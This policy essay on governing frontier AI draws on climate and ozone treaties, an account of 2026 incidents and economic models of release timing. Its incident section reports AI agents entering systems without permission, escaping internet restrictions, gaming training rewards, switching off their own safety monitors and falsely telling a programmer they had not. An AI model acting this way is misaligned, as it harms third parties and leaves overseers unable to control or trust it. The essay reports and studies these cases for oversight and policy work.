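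The IPCC has influenced policy, but unevenly. Its first report helped bring about the 1992 climate convention. Its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, which governments had requested, led many countries to adopt targets of net zero emissions by about 2050. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Most governments put off the expensive decisions even though they had a shared and careful account of the evidence for over three decades. The AI Panel is less than a year old, too new to judge its effect, but nothing in its design gives it more influence than the IPCC has.

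### The ozone treaty

Governments have occasionally agreed to restrict an industry before the science was settled. The most successful case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, they argued, ultraviolet light would break the molecules apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

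Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The hypothesis rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation, and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in a 1975 newspaper advertisement that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The case against CFCs then seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer continued emissions would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

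In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and sharing data but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. None of the models had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but the agency's software had flagged them as probable errors.

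The discovery of the ozone hole made the talks more urgent, although scientists did not yet know what had caused it. Possible explanations included CFCs and unusual winds. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would largely settle the question. The Protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Waiting would have been harmful because CFC-12, one of the most common of these gases, stays in the air for about a century on average.

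The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol expected to get the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals wrong, so they made them easy to change. From 1990, expert panels had to review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. The parties could then tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, if that majority also accounted for at least half of consumption. The new limits bound all parties, including those that had voted against them. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for rich countries. Developing countries had ten more years and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. Parties also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Every UN member has since joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980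 level by about 2066.

### What AI lacks

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, which helped the Montreal Protocol work. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, and their supply chain is even more concentrated. At several steps, such as designing AI chips and making the machines that print them, a single company has at least 80% of the world market, according to the United Nations panel. In principle, the governments of the countries where these firms are based could enforce a trade rule like the one on CFCs.

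AI mostly lacks the other conditions that made CFCs easier to regulate. CFCs did harm through a single mechanism that chemists could write in two lines, and inspectors could measure them in tonnes. AI can cause harm in dozens of ways, and there is no unit for measuring how dangerous a model is. CFCs also accounted for only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides frontier AI, so a limit on it would threaten their whole business. Countries gave up CFCs without losing any military advantage, but the US and Chinese governments both believe that a country that slowed its AI development might lose one. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model, which is impossible with a stock of CFCs.

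The comparison with CFCs partly holds for substitutes. DuPont largely stopped looking for alternatives to CFCs around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely and nobody would have paid more for them. It resumed in the mid-1980s, once international limits looked probable. Strict rules might similarly create a market for safer kinds of AI that developers have little reason to build today. But there is no guarantee that such systems would do the same work, whereas chemists in 1987 had a fairly good idea which compounds to try.

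An AI treaty could copy the Protocol's review clause more easily than its limits. A first treaty could require little more than testing and incident reports, and let the parties vote to raise the standards after each scientific review, without a new round of ratification. This would still take time, since the Protocol came thirteen years after the CFC hypothesis, under better conditions than an AI treaty would face.

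### From assessment to inspection and market access

Some people want an international body that can inspect as well as report. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. IAEA inspectors have the advantage of tracking a physical material. They check whether eight kilograms of plutonium, which they treat as roughly enough for a bomb, has gone missing. An AI agency could count chips and monitor large data centres, but developers need less computing power each year to train an equally capable model, because their methods improve. The agency would therefore have to keep lowering the amount of computing power that triggers scrutiny. It would also need the consent of the United States and China to enter the most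 important data centres.

The United Nations panel suggests a milder measure, a permanent UN platform where developers, governments and scientists could talk year-round. This might help officials learn of problems sooner, but developers could still choose what to tell them.

Another approach uses trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, much as international aviation bodies check whether countries supervise their airlines properly. Members would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

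Middle powers such as Canada, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU could start a simpler version without waiting for Washington or Beijing. They would admit a frontier model to their markets only after an institute they trusted had tested it. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, 30% of it in these countries. Refusing the tests would cost it $15 billion a year, so it would accept testing that cost $100 million. If the coalition demanded that the developer abandon a line of research worth $40 billion to it, the developer would do better to leave those markets. The coalition can therefore use market access to obtain evidence at fairly low cost, but probably can't use it to force a halt to research. Market access also gives the coalition no leverage over a model that a company uses only internally, even though an accident with such a model could affect other countries.

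The countries in such a coalition depend on the models they would be threatening to exclude, and the United States can cut off their access first. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. A coalition would be stronger if its members had their own models to fall back on or included the countries that supply the chip industry. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japan and South Korea supply essential materials and memory chips. Using that leverage would risk retaliation, so these three countries would have to decide that getting the missing evidence was worth a trade dispute with an ally.

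## Do warnings come before serious harm? The record of 2025 and 2026

A government can safely wait for evidence about AI if serious harm reliably follows smaller failures that people notice in time to act, but not if the first clear evidence is a disaster. People who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be may still disagree about whether to wait, because they expect different amounts of warning.

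A small failure is useful as a warning only if someone notices it, realises what it could lead to, and has time to respond before something worse happens.

### The continuity argument

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give reasons to expect warnings of many risks. They would handle most risks by "observe and mitigate", in which developers release a technology in stages, watch for harm and then aim safeguards at what goes wrong. They reject this approach for severe harm, which they define as harm consequential enough to significantly damage humanity. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had to rule this out by calculation, because a test could have caused the disaster.

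However, Shah and colleagues would put off preparing for severe risks that depend on abilities no foreseeable improvement in AI would bring. Precautions designed now may prove useless or unnecessary, and better ones will be easier to design once people know how those abilities arise.

Deferring a risk is safe only if the ability behind it doesn't appear suddenly. The argument therefore assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general AI abilities make no large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. It can tolerate some surprises, provided that no jump takes a model from complete failure to reliable success in one step, that jumps are rare enough for developers to handle at reasonable cost, and that each affects only a narrow skill. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still plan too poorly to carry out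 a long attack.

Some of the evidence for gradual progress is historical. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, because progress comes from many small advances. In AI, scores on broad benchmarks have tended to rise without large jumps as models grew. Even on narrow tasks, performance almost never rose from chance level to over 90% in one round of scaling.

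One risk they deferred was goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use, because they thought models were still too poor at learning new skills on the spot. The ARC-AGI puzzles test this ability. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since verified scores of about 98% on the first version of the puzzles. On the third version, released in March 2026, the best score rose from about 0.5% to 30% in July and 63% in September. The rise came in steps, but anyone who deferred the risk in March would have had six months or less to reconsider.

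### How warnings could fail

Even if models' capabilities grow continuously, a warning depends on what people see the models do. Suppose a company's agents misbehave ten times in one month and staff notice half of the cases. Eight months later, the agents misbehave 40 times in a month but hide it better, so staff notice only an eighth. Staff count five cases both times, although the misbehavior has quadrupled. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, will one day expose models that merely appear safe, but they acknowledge that it cannot yet do so.

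AI that speeds up AI research is a difficulty of another kind. Shah and colleagues consider a simple model from economics, in which AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed. If A is the efficiency of AI software, it grows as

dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β),

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ exceeds β by 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long. When the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5, the third 6 and the fourth about 4. A warning that came one doubling before the danger would give people a year to act at the start of this process but only four months by the fourth doubling.

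The evidence on whether λ exceeds β is inconclusive. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate for computer chess in which λ is 0.83 times β, so progress would slow down. For other kinds of software, the typical estimate of λ is higher than β, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, and new computers, which biases them downward.

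Shah and colleagues reply that this acceleration would not break continuity as they define it, because abilities would jump relative to the calendar but not relative to the research effort behind them. They expect AI to speed up safety research too, since it also needs people or machines to write code and run experiments. That may work inside a laboratory, but it helps outsiders much less, because they can't see how much research AI is doing there and their own decisions still take months.

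Some of this acceleration has begun. The evaluators at METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They attributed much of the change to help from AI. Amodei says current models cannot yet build their successors alone, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). People therefore still had some control over the pace.

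### The incidents of 2026

During 2026 several developers found that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission or had undermined their own monitoring. The table lists cases whose dates are at least roughly known. Most come from the companies' own statements.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned | Days from event to disclosure |
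|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Late July | 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems during a test | May | Not stated | 18 September | 110–140 |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before the press report | September, from researchers and Reuters | Over 100 |
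| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | 84 |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 from the start |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions in training | 20 September | Same day | By 25 September | About 5 |
| Two OpenAI agents disable or weaken safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | Not stated | 20 October | 17 and 14 |

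There were warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the company's network. They decided not to stop the test. The attack began two weeks later, and on 19 July agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

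The behaviour therefore escalated in steps, largely as one would expect from the continuity argument. OpenAI had several weeks' warning and did not use it. The company also found that training might have encouraged the behaviour, because agents sometimes earned rewards for finishing a task by a forbidden route. OpenAI wrote that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is partly fair, since staff at a large company see many alarms that lead to nothing. But the alarm of 27 June was about agents moving through a network without authorisation, which is quite close to what they did next.

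### Who noticed, and how soon

Most of the delays came from slow detection. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare incident and another 30 to tell the Australian government, according to the dates in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A rule like California's, requiring a report within 15 days of discovery, would have cut the total only from 84 days to 69.

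One company's disclosure also prompted others to look for incidents of their own. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its old test records after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. Two of the three organisations its models had entered did not know until Anthropic told them. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) describes a fourth case, which the company reported in September. Meta disclosed an incident of its own on 5 August. Google disclosed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

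In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its agents were behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI might have taken longer to grasp its role if Hugging Face had not been alert, but it would probably have found out eventually, because its own investigation had led it to make contact.

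Disclosure seems to have become faster since then. In September OpenAI adopted a policy of publishing incidents before it has fully fixed the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Some of the first cases it published under the policy had been discovered on 25 May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had at first decided not to disclose the wiki incident, which it considered similar to cases it had already described. It conceded that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

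The table exaggerates the improvement, however, because it cannot yet include autumn incidents with long disclosure delays. If OpenAI took 84 days to report an agent's action on 6 October, outsiders would not hear of it until 29 December. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* adds that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months.

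### Before release but after contact

Except for the October cases, these incidents arose in testing or training, so the evidence came before the public had wide access to the models involved. But the models had already entered systems belonging to people who had not agreed to be part of a test.

The incidents are also harder to interpret because they happened during tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an unreleased research model did most of the damage, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left them with access. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise is dangerous, but the attack does not show that the model would ignore a clear instruction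 to stop.

Other incidents began with ordinary research. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was looking for information about public spending on medicines. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that agents looking for authoritative public sources tried to get around protections on websites of the US Census Bureau and other agencies. OpenAI says the US government data they reached was public. These cases did less damage than the Hugging Face attack, but they are arguably stronger evidence about how agents behave in everyday use, because nobody had asked the agents to practise hacking.

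The October incidents happened during everyday work inside OpenAI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI did not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Astra was already on sale when this evidence emerged.

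Supporters of the continuity argument can point out that the deception was clumsy and people caught it. Clumsy deception may well come before skilled deception, which would give developers time to improve their monitoring. But staff would have found only the clumsy cases. One of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this.

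### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers responded to these warnings. In July Anthropic suspended the hacking tests that might reach the public internet. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and after the incident of 20 September it stopped training its most capable models.

The September case shows how much response time can depend on procedure. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent about 15 minutes after it reached an outside service, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the agent reached the service. OpenAI later found that its process had also misread alerts, sometimes treating an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it had failed to get out.

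The 11-day pause produced more evidence. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software the company used and ways to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident.

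In the first of the October incidents, two days after training resumed, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off the security alerts. The pause in training was meant mainly to keep agents off the internet, but agents without internet access can still undermine monitoring inside the company. OpenAI had also just cancelled the release of another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour.

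Anthropic's delay in November was different because no particular incident prompted it. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

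These pauses are evidence against the claim that companies will carry on no matter what they find. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long enough, because each developer chose when to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart.

### Warnings that needed no incident

Anthropic used the delay to find and repair more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. The company could search for them without waiting for an attacker to exploit them. This kind of search can often provide evidence about whether a safeguard works, long before anyone is harmed.

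On 2 December, American security officials announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The officials did not say what the companies had found. An American official said the findings were not the theoretical result Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

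Here the people who found the danger warned those who needed to act before any known attack had used it. Even so, the warning may be too late for some data. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they know how, and the US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already doing so, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for this problem. If data must stay secret for X years, replacing the encryption takes Y years, and someone will break it in Z years, some secrets will leak when

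X + Y > Z.

Medical records that must stay private for 20 years, in a system that takes five years to upgrade, are at risk if the encryption fails within the next 25 years. AI could shorten the time until the encryption fails, so that an upgrade that seemed to be on schedule is years late. No incident would reveal the delay, because the encrypted records would already have been stolen and the victims would notice nothing until someone used the data.

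Theft of a frontier model could be just as sudden. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level three on a five-level scale of protection against attackers. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A company that waits for the first successful theft can't prevent that loss, but an assessment like this can warn it in advance.

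### Did the forecasts keep up?

Even without incidents, governments could prepare if forecasts of AI's abilities were accurate. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster trend.

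If models can manage one-hour tasks now, an official who relied on the first estimate would expect them to manage eight-hour tasks after two years. The revised estimate puts the figure at about 34 hours.

The forecasts were right about the direction, and Shah and colleagues had also written in April 2025 that models might soon be capable of cyberattacks. This supports the view that people can foresee dangerous abilities. Both of the institute's estimates were too slow, which suggests that it tends to underestimate progress, but two misses are weak evidence. If errors in either direction were equally likely, two underestimates in a row would have a one-in-four chance of occurring.

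OpenAI could have learned from a perfect forecast of ability that its models would soon be able to break into a company like Hugging Face, but not that they would do so unasked. To forecast behaviour, researchers would need records of how often models overstep their instructions in many kinds of task, and companies only began publishing such records in 2026.

### Chatbots and mental health

When harm develops slowly, a product can reach most of its users before anyone has measured its effects. The mental health incidents linked to sycophantic chatbots came to light only after the chatbots were widely used. According to the United Nations panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness.

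An early warning about sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal tests and trials with small groups of users looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days and later acknowledged that it had no specific test for sycophancy.

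In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The estimate shows that the company could measure the problem. It doesn't establish that the chatbot made anyone worse, because people already in crisis may turn to it for help, and some may benefit.

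OpenAI could also have tested whether an update made such conversations more common by giving it to one randomly chosen group of users and withholding it from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% in a single week, it would need about 1.1 million users in each group, together less than 0.3% of all its users. This would be far easier than finding comparable people who use no chatbot. The experiment would count worrying conversations rather than actual harm, and it would raise questions about consent and privacy, but it could provide evidence about a new version within a week instead of years.

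Under the approach of Shah and colleagues, it makes sense to observe a harm that builds up case by case before adding safeguards. This fails if developers release the product widely without arranging to observe its effects. For chatbots, the main problem was that hardly anyone was measuring what happened to users, rather than a sudden jump in the chatbots' ability.

### What would settle the disagreement

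Supporters of waiting can fairly say that smaller failures came before the Hugging Face attack, and that none of the known incidents involving agents in 2026 came close to being a catastrophe. Advocates of acting earlier can fairly say that developers had warnings and let the tests continue, and that many of the organisations affected relied on the developers to tell them what had happened. These claims are compatible, because people can have warnings and not act on them.

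More incidents of the same kind would settle less than one might expect. Suppose investigators looked at ten serious incidents and found that a milder version had come before every one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true share of incidents without any warning could still be as high as 26%, because

(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05.

This also assumes that the next serious incident will resemble the last ten. It might not if a model deliberately hides its behaviour or someone steals a model's weights.

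It would be most useful to compare how far ahead warnings came with how long people needed to act on them. OpenAI could provide this from its review of old records if it searched for the first mild version of each behaviour and published when it occurred, when someone noticed and when the behaviour stopped. If warnings usually came months ahead and developers responded in days, waiting would look reasonable for risks of that kind. If the time between warning and harm were shrinking as models improved, the case for acting earlier would be stronger even without a disaster.

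Outside evaluators would also have to test the search by planting misbehaviour in the records and seeing how much of it the company found. If a search passed this test but found no earlier trace of a serious incident, that one incident would be enough to show that governments cannot rely on getting a warning.

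## What it costs to act too early or too late

A government that cannot count on a warning has to compare the consequences of acting too early with those of acting too late. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, originally to help governments decide whether to build on wild land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years, when it will know more about what the untouched valley is worth. If it waits, it can still build, but if it builds now, the later information will be useless because the valley will be under water. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict the irreversible activity to some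 extent. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Both arguments apply even to someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

People seem to reason this way in practice. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found that participants took less irreversible positions when they expected to learn more before their next choice, as Henry's theory predicts. The theory has exceptions, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

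The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that waiting has option value only if people will learn something in the meantime.

### Regulation sinks costs too

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that a regulation can also be hard to undo. If a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke and then learns that the smoke was harmless, nobody gets the money back. Irreversible damage is therefore a reason to regulate early and irreversible compliance costs are a reason to wait, so the better choice depends on how large and how likely each is.

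Pindyck (2001) gives an invented example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy costing $2 billion would end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, people will learn whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. By an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, adopting the policy now is worth $0.5 billion more than never adopting it. But waiting ten years, and adopting the policy only if the figure is $30, is worth $87 million more than adopting it now, because it saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and causes $1.243 billion in extra pollution damage.

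Small changes to the original example make acting now better than waiting. In that example, 2% of the pollutant breaks down each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years. For cancellation to make early action worthwhile, the government must be able to recover at least about three-quarters of the cost.

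More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. If the future damage will be either $0 or $40, the average is unchanged but the gain from waiting rises to $506 million, because a government that had acted early would regret it even more if the pollutant proved harmless. This assumes that the policy still works if the government adopts it late, which may not be true for a harm that spreads like the pandemics Kolt and colleagues describe.

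AI rules also differ in how much of their cost people can recover. A company that has to file incident reports stops paying for them when the duty ends, but one that has abandoned a product or moved its researchers abroad because of a rule may not reverse that decision when the rule is repealed. Pindyck's argument is therefore weaker against the evidence-seeking laws described earlier than against a ban on a whole kind of system.

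### One release decision over two periods

Suppose a new AI system would benefit society by 10 in each of two periods if its developer released it widely, and by 2 in each period if only a small group could use it. Gains in the two periods count equally. There is a 10% chance that the system is harmful, in which case wide release causes a total loss of H. Limited use does no harm.

Releasing the system widely at once is worth

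10 + 10 − 0.1H = 20 − 0.1H.

Now suppose that one period of limited use reveals whether the system is harmful. The developer earns 2 in that period. It then has a 90% chance of learning that the system is safe and earning 10 from wide release, and a 10% chance of learning that it is harmful and stopping all use. Starting small is worth

2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

Immediate wide release is better only if 20 − 0.1H is more than 11, which means that H must be below 90. (If limited use of a harmful system could safely continue, starting small would be worth 11.2 and the bound would be 88.)

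If limited use reveals nothing, the developer will know no more in the second period than in the first. Releasing the system widely after a delay is then worth 12 − 0.1H, which is always less than the 20 − 0.1H from releasing it widely at once. The only serious alternative is to keep the system limited in both periods, which is worth 4. Immediate wide release is better if 20 − 0.1H is more than 4, so the bound on H rises to 160.

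Finally, suppose that the developer can withdraw a harmful system after one period of wide release, with only a tenth of the loss. Society earns 10 in the first period and has a 90% chance of earning 10 in the second. Immediate wide release is worth

10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (H/10) = 19 − 0.01H.

If limited use would also have revealed the truth, the alternative is worth 11, and wide release is better as long as H is below 800. If limited use would have revealed nothing, the alternative is worth 4, and wide release is better as long as H is below 1,500.

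| Immediate wide release is better if H is below | Limited use reveals the truth | Limited use reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a wide release | 90 | 160 |
| The developer can withdraw after one period with a tenth of the loss | 800 | 1,500 |

The right choice therefore depends heavily on whether people learn anything from small-scale use and whether the developer can reverse a release. Two people who agree about everything else, including the chance of harm, could disagree about the right choice for a loss of 500 because one is thinking of a hosted chatbot and the other of an open-weight model.

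The example also shows how an ordinary calculation can leave out option value. If H is 120, immediate wide release is worth 8 and permanent limited use is worth 4, so an official who compares only those two will choose wide release. But if limited use reveals the truth, starting with limited use is worth 11.

If the chance of harm is p instead of 10%, the bounds of 90, 160 and 800 become 8/p + 10, 16/p and 80/p. At 1% they are 810, 1,600 and 8,000. When limited use is informative, making a release reversible raises the bound about ninefold, nearly as much as a tenfold fall in the probability of harm. This is encouraging because engineers and lawmakers can influence reversibility even if people never agree on the probability.

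If the harm H is enormous, as with human extinction, wide release is the worse choice in every version of the calculation. But if we learn nothing from limited use, a temporary delay doesn't help either. The calculation then supports a lasting restriction, and people who want a pause of a few months have to explain what they expect to learn from it.

Pindyck's point fits into the same example. Suppose a law enforces the limited release, and there is a probability s that the law stays in force even after the system proves safe. Starting small is then worth

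2 + 0.9 × [10(1 − s) + 2s] = 11 − 7.2s,

and the bound of 90 becomes 90 + 72s. If the law has an even chance of outlasting its purpose, the bound is 126. If the law is certain to stay, it is 162, practically the same as if the trial had revealed nothing. Evidence is of little use to a government that cannot change its rules in response.

### What economic models recommend

Acemoglu and Lensman built the best-known economic model of this question in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024, first circulated in 2023). In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become. Once a disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back. People learn about the danger only with time, at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the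 technology, and they lower their estimate of the risk with each year that passes without a disaster.

The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. Private firms would adopt it too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, the government could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

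Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the result with a technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology could not give it up, and the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. According to their formula, no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years, and half should have adopted it by year 35. The initial wait is long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one.

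If the new technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because a faster-growing technology would also do more damage, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. This result applies only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

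These figures are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn of "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values they used. Over a billion people already use AI every week, so governments can no longer choose a path that starts with no adoption. The more lasting result is that governments should allow adoption most slowly where a mistake would be largest and hardest to reverse.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption about learning. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of potential users who adopt it. If people can abandon a harmful technology, the best choice in this model is to adopt it either fully at once or not at all.

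Suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 a period, but causes damage of 100 a period if the technology is harmful. People value the second period at 90% of the first, and can abandon the technology after the first if it proves harmful. With a 15% chance of harm, adopting it for one period loses 5 on average. The 85% chance of gaining another 10 in the second period is worth 7.65 today, so adoption is worth 2.65 overall. A mildly pessimistic government should therefore allow AI to find out whether it is harmful. When people cannot abandon the technology, Gans finds that an optimistic government should be more cautious than if it expected to learn nothing, while a pessimistic one may still want to allow some use.

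Using the example of genetically modified organisms, Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual reason for waiting may disappear if only an irreversible step, such as releasing them, can provide the missing information.

Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Gans's assumption seems too demanding for common accidents. If 1% of a billion potential users have 30 conversations each in a month, a harm that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about 300 times. Gans's model would put the chance of discovering it at 1%, but someone watching for it would almost certainly notice. His assumption is more realistic for effects on employment, which may not appear until AI is in use across an economy. Testing for dangerous biological knowledge is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume, because researchers can do it without a public release,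 though the trials take months.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They assume that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, either because others bear part of the harm or because the developer gains disproportionately from success. They also assume that nobody can reverse an increase in the technology's scale. The regulator does not know how the developer learns or exactly what the developer wants, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

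An "adaptive speed limit" caps how far a developer may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. A developer that knows more may go slower, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never leaves society worse off. They also prove that, among the rules that do best in the worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

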